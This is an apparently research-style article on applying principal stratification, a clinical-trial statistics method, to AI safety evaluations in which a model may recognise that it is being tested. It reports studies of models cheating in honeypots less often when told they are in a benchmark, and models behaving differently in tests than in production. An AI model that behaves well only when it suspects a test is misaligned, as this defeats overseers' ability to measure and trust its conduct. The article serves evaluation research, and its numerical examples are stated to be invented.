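# Principal stratification for AI evaluations whose sandbox suppresses the behaviour being measured

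## Principal stratification and tests that change what they measure

Principal stratification is a statistical method for comparing two treatments when something that happens after treatment begins interferes with the comparison. Clinical trials often have this problem because some patients stop taking the drug, others die before anyone can measure their quality of life, and the drug may itself change who stops and who dies. If it does, the patients left in each half of the trial are different sorts of people, so comparing them mixes the effect of the drug with the differences between the people. Principal stratification groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment and compares the treatments within those groups. According to *Principal Stratification*, a set of course slides, James Robins first mentioned the basic idea in 1986. Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald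 Rubin developed it in 1996 for trials in which people do not follow their assigned treatment, and Constantine Frangakis and Rubin named it in 2002.

Tests of AI systems raise a similar difficulty. Developers and outside evaluators often run a language model in a sandbox, a controlled environment with imitation files, tools and users, to find out whether it will cheat, deceive or cause damage. They mainly want to know what the model does outside the sandbox. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a safety evaluation as an inference from performance in a test to behaviour under deployment conditions that the test did not include. That inference fails if the sandbox changes the behaviour under study. No published study appears to have applied principal stratification to this problem, though the method seems well suited to it. There are two treatments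 (sandbox and ordinary use), an outcome (misbehaviour) and an intermediate event that complicates the comparison, since the model may work out that someone is testing it.

### Blocking and recognition

A sandbox can suppress misbehaviour by blocking it. Without an internet connection, a model cannot copy files to an outside server, so the test will record no such copying even if the model would do it with a working connection. An evaluator can recover some of the missing information by counting attempts instead of completed acts. But a model without an email tool never attempts to send an email, and a model that meets an error at step two of a plan may never reach step five.

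A sandbox that leaves every action open can still suppress misbehaviour if the model recognises the test and refrains. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would greatly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats in this environment without the line. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

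This problem has already affected evaluations in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model stated too often that it was being tested. OpenAI also writes, in a post on this kind of reasoning, that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

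Working tools fix blocking, while more realistic tasks may prevent recognition. A low misbehaviour rate in the sandbox doesn't show which of the two caused it, and both can occur in a single run. A dead network connection, for example, stops the action and is also a clue that the environment is artificial.

A sandbox can increase bad behaviour as well as suppress it, though suppression is the usual worry. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test precisely because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety-relevant decisions by six models in tests with comparable decisions in production, and all six did worse in the tests. The method should therefore estimate the difference in behaviour between the two settings without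 assuming its sign.

### Arms, units and potential outcomes

The arms of an experiment are the groups that receive different treatments. The model runs in a controlled test environment in the sandbox arm and in ordinary use in the deployment arm. A unit is whatever receives a treatment, such as a patient in a clinical trial. For a language model, a unit can be a task or a single run of the model on a task.

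Each unit has two potential outcomes: what the model would do on it in the sandbox and what the model would do on it in deployment. The sandbox's effect on that unit is the difference between them. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, treat causal inference as a missing-data problem because we can observe at most one of each unit's potential outcomes. Random assignment solves this problem for averages. If a coin flip decides whether each task runs in the sandbox or in deployment, the two sets of tasks differ only by chance, and the difference between their misbehaviour rates estimates the sandbox's average effect.

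Unlike a patient, who cannot receive both treatments in the same week, a language model can be run on the same task in both arms. This helps somewhat when the units are tasks. It helps much less when the units are single runs, because a model chooses its words partly at random, and a second run might have differed even in the same arm. Saying what a particular run would have been in the other arm requires a coupling, a rule that links the randomness of a run in one arm to that of a run in the other. Developers also cannot observe both outcomes when they test a model before release, because the deployment outcomes do not exist yet.

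Principal stratification also relies on an assumption that Ding and Li state for all work of this kind. The outcome for one unit must not depend on which arm the other units were assigned to, and each arm must come in a single version. The second requirement is hard to meet for AI because "deployment" covers a chat window, a coding tool and an agent on a company's own servers, and the same model may behave differently in each. An analyst therefore has to specify which deployment is meant.

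A model's true behaviour can then be defined as its outcome in the deployment arm. For a set of tasks, it is the rate at which the model would misbehave if all of them arose in ordinary use. The definition does not refer to hidden intentions, or to what the model would do if it were certain that nobody was watching. This matters because models also mistake some real use for a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in production these false alarms largely involve users who are informally trying out the model's abilities or who want help with school assignments. If a model behaves well towards a real student because it mistakes the homework for a test of the model, the definition still counts that as good behaviour. Neither arm shows how the model would act if it had no suspicion of being tested, which would require a third condition.

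### Recognition as a post-treatment variable

A post-treatment variable, such as refusal of a task or recognition, occurs after the arm is set and may be changed by it. By contrast, a prompt's language and a task's difficulty are fixed before anyone chooses the arm, so an analyst can safely sort runs by them.

Recognition means that the model treats an interaction as a test, whether or not it says so. Verbalised recognition is the part that appears in the model's written reasoning or answer. Evaluators mostly measure the verbalised part because it is easy to find. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a second model as a judge to count such statements by Beam in safety tests and deployment traffic, and warns that a lack of them is no evidence that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* supports this warning. It examined the internal states of six open-weight models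 and found that all six distinguished evaluation from deployment at some layer of the network. Detector error is a separate problem, so the definitions and the example below assume a detector that never misses recognition or reports it where there is none.

Published figures can also combine recognition with its consequences. Anthropic scored transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested, using readouts of the model's internal states, and 43% scored 6 or more. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that a transcript reaches 6 only if the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. A run in which the model recognised the test and carried on as before would score lower. The 43% therefore counts only recognition that made some difference, so it is not a rate of recognition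 in the sense used here. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of that difference. Principal stratification needs separate measurements of recognition and the outcome.

### The four strata

Each unit falls into one of four principal strata, depending on whether the model would recognise a test if the unit were assigned to the sandbox arm, and whether it would mistakenly think it was being tested if the unit were assigned to the deployment arm.

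| Principal stratum | In the sandbox | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Never-recognising | no recognition | no recognition |
| Sandbox-only | recognition | no recognition |
| Always-recognising | recognition | recognition |
| Deployment-only | no recognition | recognition |

Medical statisticians use the same grid with survival in place of recognition. In *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, the four groups are the always-survivors, the protected (who survive only with the treatment), the harmed (who survive only without it) and the never-survivors.

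Let S(1) stand for recognition if the unit goes to the sandbox and S(0) for recognition if it goes to deployment, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The stratum is the pair (S(1), S(0)), so a sandbox-only unit is (1, 0). We use the pair because the arm cannot alter it. Sending a unit to the sandbox lets us observe S(1) but not S(0), yet both values were fixed beforehand, much as a patient's blood group is the same whichever drug the patient gets. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) explains that comparing outcomes within a stratum is legitimate because the stratum works as a pre-treatment characteristic, whereas comparing outcomes among units with the same observed recognition can bias the result.

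A principal effect is the difference in outcomes between the arms within one principal stratum. Every principal effect is a causal effect because it compares the same kind of units in both arms.

The grid also shows that the sandbox can change which units trigger recognition without changing the overall recognition rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that, outside its jailbreak evaluation (attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards), verbalised recognition in the tests was in line with the normal level in deployment. That is reassuring about the realism of the tests. But suppose the rate were a hypothetical 5% in both arms. The same 5% of units might trigger recognition in both, in which case the sandbox has changed nothing, or one 5% might trigger it only in the sandbox and a different 5% only in deployment.

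### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 units and, unrealistically, that we know both potential outcomes for each. In 400 units, the model never recognises a test, and it misbehaves in 10% of them in either arm. In another 500, it recognises a test only in the sandbox, and it misbehaves in 2% of them in the sandbox and 20% in deployment. In the remaining 100, it "recognises" a test in both arms, mistakenly in deployment, and it misbehaves in 2% of them in either arm. There are no units in which it "recognises" a test only in deployment.

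| Stratum | Units | Misbehaviour in deployment | Misbehaviour in the sandbox | Principal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-recognising | 400 | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 0 |
| Sandbox-only | 500 | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) | −18 points |
| Always-recognising | 100 | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 0 |
| All units | 1,000 | 142 (14.2%) | 52 (5.2%) | −9.0 points |

The true misbehaviour rate is 14.2%, but the rate measured in the sandbox is 5.2%. The whole 9-point shortfall comes from the sandbox-only stratum, which makes up half the units and has an effect of 18 points.

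The table includes no blocking. If the sandbox also blocked half of the misbehaviour in the never-recognising units, their sandbox rate would fall from 10% to 5%. The overall sandbox rate would drop to 3.2%, and the never-recognising stratum would have a principal effect of −5 points. Recognition cannot cause those 5 points, because units in that stratum don't recognise the test in either arm. The strata can therefore partly separate suppression by recognition from suppression by blocking. They can't do so fully, because in the sandbox-only stratum the model recognises the test and also faces whatever the sandbox blocks, so an 18-point effect there could come from either or both.

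### Why discarding the recognised runs fails

An obvious remedy for recognition is to discard the sandbox runs in which the model recognised the test and report the misbehaviour rate in the rest. In the original version of the example, without blocking, the evaluator discards 600 runs and keeps 400. Of these, 40 show misbehaviour, so the evaluator reports 10%.

The 10% estimate is closer to the true 14.2% than 5.2% is, which is part of the remedy's appeal, but it is still well short. The 400 surviving runs contain only never-recognising units, and 10% is the right answer for them. The discarded runs include the 500 units on which the deployed model would misbehave most. This pattern is invented but plausible, because a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat offers more temptation and also looks more like a trap.

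With different numbers, the error would change size or sign. If the model misbehaved in deployment on only 5% of the sandbox-only units, the true rate would be 6.7%, and the same 10% from the surviving runs would be too high. The remedy gives the correct answer only if the deployment rate in the sandbox-only stratum is 11.6%, and the sandbox runs contain no information about that rate.

A more careful evaluator with access to deployment data might compare unrecognised runs in the sandbox with unrecognised runs in deployment. This also fails, and more deceptively. The model misbehaves in 40 of the 400 sandbox units (10%) and 140 of the 900 deployment units (15.6%), so the sandbox appears to lower misbehaviour by 5.6 points even when the model does not recognise a test. The evaluator may then look for a broken tool or a blocked connection, but there is none, because the sandbox has no effect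 in the units where the model never recognises a test.

The two groups looked alike because both were labelled unrecognised. The unrecognised sandbox runs are all from the 400 never-recognising units. The unrecognised deployment runs include those same 400 units plus the 500 sandbox-only units, which raise no suspicion in ordinary use. Sandbox-only units make up 56% of the unrecognised deployment group and are absent from the sandbox group. In deployment they misbehave 10 points more often than the never-recognising units, which produces the spurious 5.6 points (56% of 10).

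Comparing the recognised runs produces the opposite mistake. Misbehaviour occurs in 12 of 600 such runs in the sandbox and 2 of 100 in deployment, a rate of 2% in both. The sandbox therefore seems to have no effect on recognised runs, although the 600 include every unit on which it lowers misbehaviour by 18 points. Averaging the two comparisons, which is roughly what a regression does when it "controls for" recognition, doesn't help either, because any weighted average of 5.6 and 0 points lies between them, and the average effect is 9.0 points.

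This kind of error is usually called bias from conditioning on a post-treatment variable, and it was known long before language models. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with an imaginary trial of a civics course meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose the analyst compares only students with low political interest, measured after the course. Those who took the course are hard to interest in politics and come disproportionately from poor families. Those who didn't take it include many whom the course would have interested. The second group may well vote more, which would make the course look harmful even though it did no harm. They show algebraically that the conditional comparison equals the true effect plus a term for every characteristic, measured or unmeasured, on which the selected groups have come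 to differ. In the sandbox example, the unmeasured characteristic is the stratum.

They add that the bias can be any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample does not reduce it. If every count in the invented example were a hundred times larger, the results would still be 10% and 15.6%, with narrower error bars.

Experienced researchers often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed the 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. About a quarter dropped or subsetted cases based on such a variable. One common form is to exclude participants who fail a manipulation check, a question that tests whether they noticed the treatment. Discarding the runs in which a model noticed the test is the same kind of exclusion, except that it removes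 the cases where the treatment was noticed instead of those where it wasn't.

One could try to measure recognition beforehand, so that it becomes a harmless pre-treatment variable. With human respondents, the early question may itself prime them to react differently to the treatment, a problem that *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses. With a language model, the analogous step would be to ask whether a task looks like a test and then set the task in the same conversation, which is very likely to make the model suspicious. A separate copy of the model could answer the question instead, but its answer would only predict recognition in the run, not measure it.

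### What the method promises, and what stays hidden

Comparing the arms with no runs discarded remains valid if assignment was random. In the example, this gives 5.2% against 14.2%. An evaluator with trustworthy deployment data can read the true rate of the behaviour directly from that arm, without principal stratification. The method adds an account of where the gap comes from. The overall effect is the average of the principal effects, each weighted by the share of units in its stratum, as Ding and Li show for the general case. Estimates of these effects and shares would show how many units change their recognition between the arms, how much behaviour changes along with it, and whether the sandbox alters behaviour even where recognition stays the same. This would help an evaluator decide whether to rebuild the tools or rewrite the tasks.

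Stratum membership is normally hidden. If the model recognises the test in a sandbox run, the unit may be sandbox-only or always-recognising, and only the missing deployment run would show which. If the model shows no recognition in a deployment run, the unit may be never-recognising or sandbox-only. The same problem arises in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which deals with trials of online therapies. Nobody can observe which patients would complete both treatments, so the analyst must rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

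Even the sizes of the strata are undetermined at first. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 units show recognition in the sandbox and 100 in deployment. Strata of 400, 500, 100 and 0 (in the order of the first table) fit those totals. Strata of 300, 600, 0 and 100 also fit, and in that case every unit that raises a false alarm in deployment would show no recognition in the sandbox.

Analysts narrow the possibilities by assumption, and a few assumptions do most of the work:

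- Monotonicity is the assumption that the sandbox never moves the post-treatment variable in the unexpected direction for any unit. For recognition, it empties the deployment-only stratum. In the example it leaves 400, 500 and 100 as the only sizes that fit.
- The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the arm does not affect the outcome where it leaves the post-treatment variable unchanged. Blocking violates it directly.
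- Principal ignorability is the assumption that, given observed features such as the type of task, the strata mixed together in an arm have the same average outcome there.

When the assumptions are too weak to determine a single value for an effect, the analyst can report bounds, which are the smallest and largest values that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

Bounds also show how much a sandbox alone can establish. Suppose an evaluator has only the sandbox runs from the example, before the model's release, and assumes both monotonicity and the exclusion restriction. Behaviour in the 400 unrecognised runs would then be the same in deployment, including 40 cases of misbehaviour. Without deployment data, any or all of the other 600 could be sandbox-only units, and neither assumption links those units' behaviour in the sandbox to their behaviour in deployment. The model might misbehave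 in none of the 600 or in all of them, so the bounds on its rate of misbehaviour in deployment run from 4% to 64%.

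## Clinical trials: what the method can estimate and on what assumptions

Evaluators who can randomise tasks between the two arms learn far more than they would from sandbox runs alone. Statisticians studied drug trials in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment and others die before anyone can measure the outcome, and worked out how much such randomisation can show. The sandbox calculations below apply the trial formulas to the same 1,000 invented units and do not come from published studies.

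### Patients who do not take their treatment

Suppose a trial encourages a random half of its patients to get a flu shot. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) divide such patients into four groups: always-takers get the shot with or without encouragement, never-takers refuse it either way, compliers get it only if encouraged, and defiers would get it only if not encouraged. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated patients is misleading because people who seek out a shot may differ in health from people who avoid it. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, suggest that in a real trial of this kind the never-takers may be the strongest patients and the always-takers the weakest.

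The 1996 paper showed how to estimate the effect among compliers instead. The derivation starts from the average effect of encouragement across the whole trial, which is the average of the four groups' effects, weighted by their shares:

average effect = sum over the four groups of (share of group × effect in group)

Four assumptions let an analyst turn this into a calculation. No interference between patients means that each has a single outcome under each assignment, though this is doubtful for flu because vaccinated people may infect fewer others. Because assignment is randomised, the difference between the two halves' average outcomes estimates the left side of the equation. The exclusion restriction sets the effect to zero for always-takers and never-takers, because encouragement does not change whether they get the shot. Monotonicity removes the defiers, leaving only the compliers'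 term.

The compliers' share comes from counting shots. In the encouraged half, always-takers and compliers get one. In the other half, only always-takers do. Randomisation makes the share of always-takers the same in both halves, so subtracting one proportion from the other leaves the compliers. Dividing by that share gives

complier effect = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in the proportion who got the shot

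In the sandbox example, the sandbox plays the part of encouragement and recognition plays the part of the shot, so the sandbox-only units are the compliers. The misbehaviour rate is 5.2% in the sandbox and 14.2% in deployment, and the recognition rates are 60% and 10%. The formula gives

(5.2 − 14.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = −18 points

This is the true effect in the sandbox-only stratum, and the evaluator gets it without identifying which units belong there. The estimate would be much noisier if the sandbox had a smaller effect on recognition. If the recognition rates differed by 5 percentage points, the evaluator would divide by 0.05, which would multiply any chance error in the numerator by twenty.

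Rubin's *Rejoinder* (2006) argues for focusing on compliers because they are the only group of patients that anyone can observe both with and without the treatment. Always-takers always have the treatment and never-takers never do, so neither group provides evidence about its effect. Likewise, two-arm data on always-recognising units cannot show how the model would behave on them without recognition.

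The formula needs the exclusion restriction only in the strata where recognition stays the same, so the −18 points still include any effect of blocking on sandbox-only units. Attributing all 18 points to recognition requires a further assumption.

Ding and Lu consider the exclusion restriction plausible in double-blind trials, where patients do not know their assignment, and doubtful in open-label trials, where they do. A sandbox resembles an open-label trial with different equipment in each arm. If the sandbox in the example also blocks half of the misbehaviour in units where the model never recognises a test, the sandbox rate falls to 3.2% and the formula gives (3.2 − 14.2) ÷ 0.5 = −22 points. The extra 4 points come entirely from this blocking, but the formula includes them in the estimated effect for the sandbox-only stratum.

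According to Ding and Lu, data can refute monotonicity if the post-treatment variable is less common in the treatment arm, but the opposite result does not confirm it. They suggest varying the ratio of deployment-only to sandbox-only units to see how the estimate changes. Here the ratio cannot exceed one sixth, because only 100 deployment runs show recognition, so the deployment-only stratum has at most 100 units, against 600 in the sandbox-only stratum. If the analyst keeps the exclusion restriction but allows any ratio up to that limit, the effect in the sandbox-only stratum lies between −24.1 and −14.7 points. Even a serious failure of monotonicity would therefore leave the conclusion largely unchanged in this example. The exclusion restriction matters much more, as the second trial problem shows.

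### Patients who die before the outcome is measured

Rubin met this problem before the method had a name. In the early 1990s he advised the drug company AMGEN on a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys motor neurons. The main outcome was a measure of lung capacity two years after randomisation, and many patients died before then. People working on the trial were trying to treat the absent scores as missing data. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, objects that the scores of dead patients are undefined, so there is nothing to fill in. His solution was included in a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Frangakis and Rubin's general framework of 2002, which grew out of the 1996 work on compliance, later gave that solution a formal structure.

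Rubin explains it with an artificial example in which a higher score means a better quality of life:

| Principal stratum | Share of patients | Average score if treated | Average score if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Live only if untreated | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | dead | dead |

The treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also raises the score by an average of 200 points among patients who would live with or without it, the only stratum with a score in both cases. Statisticians call this 200-point difference the survivor average causal effect.

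An analyst sees quality-of-life scores only for the survivors in each arm. Of the treated survivors, a third would have lived anyway and two thirds would have died without the drug, and their average score is 700. Of the untreated survivors, half would also have lived on the drug and half would have died on it, and their average is 750. The drug therefore appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises it by 200 for patients who would live either way. Comparing only the unrecognised runs in a sandbox evaluation produces the same error.

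Giving the dead a score of zero would avoid undefined scores. Edward Korn, one of the discussants, favoured giving them the lowest possible score. Rubin replies that this mixes the effect of the drug with a judgement about how bad death is compared with a poor quality of life, and patients disagree about that. If the four strata were of equal size, the zeros would make the average effect zero (200 + 600 − 800 + 0), although the drug would help everyone whose scores with and without it can be compared.

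The complier formula does no better. When the dead are scored as zero, the average scores are 420 and 300, and dividing their difference by the 0.2 difference in survival gives 600, a number that Rubin calls "unrelated to anything real". Both of the formula's special assumptions are false here. Monotonicity fails because the drug kills some patients who would otherwise live. The exclusion restriction assumes no effect among patients who would live either way, but that is the effect the trial is meant to estimate.

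Unlike a patient who dies, a model that recognises a test still produces an outcome, so there is an effect to estimate in every stratum. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the sandbox changes behaviour in runs where it does not change recognition has the same problem as Rubin, because the exclusion restriction would assume that there is no such effect.

### Bounds without the exclusion restriction

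Monotonicity alone reveals which stratum some patients belong to. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* shows this with survival in a trial of remote care for older people. If treatment never causes a death, untreated patients who survive must be always-survivors, and treated patients who die must be never-survivors. The other two observed groups are mixtures. Treated survivors include always-survivors and patients saved by the treatment, while untreated patients who die include never-survivors and patients whom treatment would have saved.

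The analyst knows the proportions in each mixture but not which group each patient belongs to. Assuming that the always-survivors have the best outcomes in the mixture gives the largest possible effect on them, and assuming that they have the worst gives the smallest. Junni Zhang and Rubin derived bounds of this kind in 2003.

Rubin's article gives the bounds for his example without the arithmetic. One can reproduce them by assuming that every patient scores the average of their stratum. Under monotonicity, the 40% who survive untreated are all always-survivors, with an average of 750. Among the treated, 60% survive, so always-survivors make up two thirds of the treated survivors. A third of the treated survivors score 900 and the rest score 600. The always-survivors among them therefore average at most 750, if they are the best-scoring two thirds, and at least 600, if they are the worst-scoring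 two thirds. Subtracting the untreated average of 750 gives an effect between −150 and 0.

| Assumptions | Bounds on the effect for patients who live either way |
|---|---|
| None | −200 to 200 |
| Monotonicity | −150 to 0 |
| Stochastic dominance | −100 to 150 |
| Both | −50 to 0 |

Stochastic dominance here means that patients who would survive in either arm are on average at least as healthy as the other survivors in their arm. The true effect is +200, but every interval that uses an assumption excludes it because both assumptions are false in this example. The narrowest interval is the most misleading, so a narrow interval is not evidence that an analysis is sound.

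If monotonicity holds for the sandbox but the exclusion restriction may not, the strata keep their sizes of 400, 500 and 100, and the sandbox rate in never-recognising units is still 10%. Their deployment rate is less certain, because they and the sandbox-only units have 140 cases of misbehaviour between them, and the data don't show how those cases are divided. The rate is 35% if all 140 cases are in never-recognising units and 0% if none are. The effect of the sandbox on these units therefore lies between 10 − 35 = −25 points and 10 − 0 = +10 points.

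The same reasoning gives bounds for the other strata:

| Stratum | Sandbox rate | Deployment rate | Bounds on the effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-recognising | 10% | 0% to 35% | −25 to +10 points | 0 |
| Sandbox-only | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 28% | −28 to +2.4 points | −18 points |
| Always-recognising | 0% to 12% | 2% | −2 to +10 points | 0 |

These ranges depend on one another, since the weighted average of the three effects must equal the measured −9 points. At one end, the effect in never-recognising units is −25 points and the sandbox-only units never misbehave in deployment, so the sandbox has no misbehaviour to suppress in them. Broken tools or missing permissions would then explain the whole shortfall, and making the tasks more realistic would not reduce it. At the other end, the sandbox increases misbehaviour in never-recognising units by 10 points, and recognition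 suppresses more misbehaviour than the evaluator feared.

So evaluators cannot determine from two-arm data on behaviour and recognition, however much they collect, whether recognition or blocking is responsible. In this example, separating the two depends almost entirely on the exclusion restriction. Ding and Lu report that in medicine, too, bounds without such assumptions are often too wide to be informative. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) extends the approach from always-survivors to other strata, but leaves out patients who would die under either treatment, because the data contain no valid information about their outcomes.

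### Principal scores

Better information about the units can replace the exclusion restriction. In the ALS trial, doctors had measured each patient's lung capacity before treatment, and those measurements predicted both survival and later lung capacity well. In an idealised version that Rubin adds to his example, patients who live either way start with scores of around 800, those whom the drug saves around 500, those whom it kills around 900, and those who die either way around 300. Someone who knows the starting score therefore knows the stratum, and can recover the true effect of +200 by comparing the arms within it.

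Few features sort patients this cleanly, and in the ordinary case Ding and Lu use principal scores, the probabilities that a unit belongs to each stratum given features fixed before treatment. Under monotonicity, the analyst can estimate these from the post-treatment variable alone. For any type of task, the share recognised in deployment is the probability of being always-recognising, the share unrecognised in the sandbox is the probability of being never-recognising, and the remainder is sandbox-only. Ding and Lu regard not needing the outcomes at this stage as an advantage, because the analyst cannot choose a model of the strata based on the result it gives.

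Principal ignorability then connects the scores to the outcomes. Its weaker form assumes that, among units with the same features, never-recognising and sandbox-only units have the same average outcome in deployment, and sandbox-only and always-recognising units have the same average outcome in the sandbox. The analyst can then reweight each mixed group to match the features of the stratum of interest.

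Without any features, principal ignorability fails in the sandbox example. Assuming it would give the never-recognising and sandbox-only units the same deployment rate of 15.6%, when the true rates are 10% and 20%. The estimated effect in never-recognising units would be 10 − 15.6 = −5.6 points, the same spurious effect that comes from comparing unrecognised runs in the two arms. In sandbox-only units it would be −13.6 points, which is too small in magnitude.

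Now suppose that the evaluator has also sorted the tasks into tempting ones, with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and plain ones. These numbers are invented as well:

| | Tempting tasks | Plain tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never-recognising units | 80 | 320 |
| Sandbox-only units | 300 | 200 |
| Always-recognising units | 50 | 50 |
| Misbehaviour in unrecognised deployment runs | 30% | 5% |

The evaluator can work out the unit counts from the recognition rates. Of the 430 tempting tasks, 350 trigger recognition in the sandbox and 50 in deployment, so 80 are never-recognising and 300 are sandbox-only. The principal score for never-recognising is 80/430, or 19%, on a tempting task and 320/570, or 56%, on a plain one.

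A fifth of the never-recognising units are tempting tasks, so their estimated deployment rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Three fifths of the sandbox-only units are tempting tasks, so their estimated rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If recognised sandbox runs show 2% misbehaviour for both types of task, the estimated effects are 0 for the never-recognising units and −18 points for the sandbox-only units. The evaluator gets both effects right without using the exclusion restriction.

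The calculation works because the example assumes that the two strata misbehave equally often in deployment within each type of task. This may not hold for real tasks. If, among the tempting tasks, the most tempting ones also look most like traps, sandbox-only units will misbehave more in deployment than never-recognising units of the same type. A finer measure of temptation would help, as long as it is based only on the task as it was before the run.

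Since the data cannot confirm principal ignorability, Ding and Lu argue that an analysis should always show how the answer changes when it fails. For deployment, they use the ratio of the average outcome in one stratum to that in the other, given the same features. In the example without task types, this is the sandbox-only deployment rate divided by the never-recognising one:

| Assumed ratio of deployment rates | Estimated effect in never-recognising units |
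|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11.5 points |
| 1 (principal ignorability) | −5.6 points |
| 2 (the truth in the example) | 0 |
| 4 | +4.2 points |

An evaluator who believes the model recognises tests mainly on tasks where it would otherwise misbehave should choose a ratio above 1. Any ratio above 2 turns the apparent suppression into an increase. The table doesn't show which ratio is right, but it makes the disagreement specific enough for people who know the tasks to debate.

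The data can at least show that some pairs of assumptions are incompatible. Ding and Lu point out that principal ignorability and the exclusion restriction together imply equal average outcomes after reweighting. With no features, that means equal misbehaviour rates in unrecognised sandbox and deployment runs. In the example, these rates are 10% and 15.6%, so with enough data the evaluator would know that at least one of the two assumptions is false, but not which.

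Rubin also describes separating the strata in a mixture by assuming that scores within each stratum follow a bell curve, then looking for two overlapping curves. Even in his convenient example, this leaves two possible effects for patients who would live under either assignment, +100 and +200. The method cannot help when each run has a yes-or-no outcome, because a mixture of two rates is another rate. Sandbox evaluations usually record misbehaviour as yes or no, so informative features matter more for them than for many drug trials.

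Principal scores can be used without a randomised trial. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) develop estimators of principal effects and apply them to two observational studies. An evaluator who compares sandbox tasks with existing deployment traffic also lacks randomisation, and must further assume that the recorded features account for the differences between the two sets of tasks.

### The dispute over strata that nobody can observe

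All of these techniques estimate effects in groups whose members nobody can list, and critics have asked whether such groups are worth studying. The computer scientist Judea Pearl began the best-known exchange on this question with *Principal Stratification — a Goal or a Tool?* (2011). He objects that researchers let the method determine their questions, when "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions." He accepts classifying units by how they respond, using compliers to approximate an effect in the whole population, and studying a stratum that is interesting in itself, such as patients who would survive with or without treatment.

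Pearl's main example is the direct effect of a treatment, the part that does not pass through some intermediate variable. A principal-stratum version covers only units where the treatment leaves the intermediate variable unchanged. On that definition, he notes, a grandfather's income has a direct effect on a child's education only in families where the income did not affect the father's education. Similarly, the never-recognising and always-recognising strata show the sandbox's effect when recognition is unchanged, but only for 500 of the 1,000 units. An evaluator who wants to know how much blocking occurs across all the tasks is asking a different question.

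Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further and argue that principal strata are meaningful only when some real feature, measurable before treatment, determines how a unit would respond to each assignment. A perfectly rational patient with known preferences might meet this condition. But real patients often react differently from how they said they would, and if their reactions are partly random, Dawid and Didelez think it makes no sense to ask which stratum a patient is in. A language model whose output is partly random is open to the same objection, at least when each unit is a single run.

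Rubin takes potential outcomes less literally than this criticism suggests. When Li and Mealli (2014), in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin*, asked him whether potential outcomes exist in people as fixed quantities, he said that they are a device for causal inference and that a person's potential outcomes could change over time. His reply answers the charge that he believes in permanent hidden labels, but it does not explain how to interpret a principal effect when a unit might respond differently on another occasion.

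Even if the strata exist, they may be of little use for decisions. A doctor choosing a treatment cannot tell which patients would survive either way, so Dawid and Didelez prefer the decision-theoretic alternatives that Sjölander and Joffe proposed in their replies to Pearl. *Conditional Separable Effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) adds that the always-survivors may not exist, or may be a highly unusual part of the population. Robins and his colleagues now prefer to split a treatment into components that a future trial could assign separately.

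Their other objection is that estimating a principal effect usually requires assumptions about how the same person would fare under each of two treatments, when the person can receive only one. No real experiment could show such assumptions to be false. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the same criticism.

Defenders reply that some scientific questions are about these groups. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson's *Commentary* on Pearl (2011) makes this argument for HIV vaccine trials. A vaccine might fail to prevent infection but make the resulting disease milder, and a comparison of infected people in the two arms would be biased if the vaccine also changed who became infected. Comparing only people who would become infected in either arm avoids that bias. Gilbert and colleagues do agree that one popular principal-stratum measure, used to judge whether an immune response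 can stand in for protection, is not of ultimate scientific interest. Rubin thinks that even an individual patient can use the results. Someone healthier than the typical trial participant may judge that they probably belong to one of the healthier strata, and weigh the treatment accordingly.

Dawid and Didelez, two of the critics, also accept that the effect on compliers could be of direct interest, because a doctor can encourage patients to take a drug but cannot force them. Pearl warns, however, that people who comply in a study may not comply outside it, where their incentives are different.

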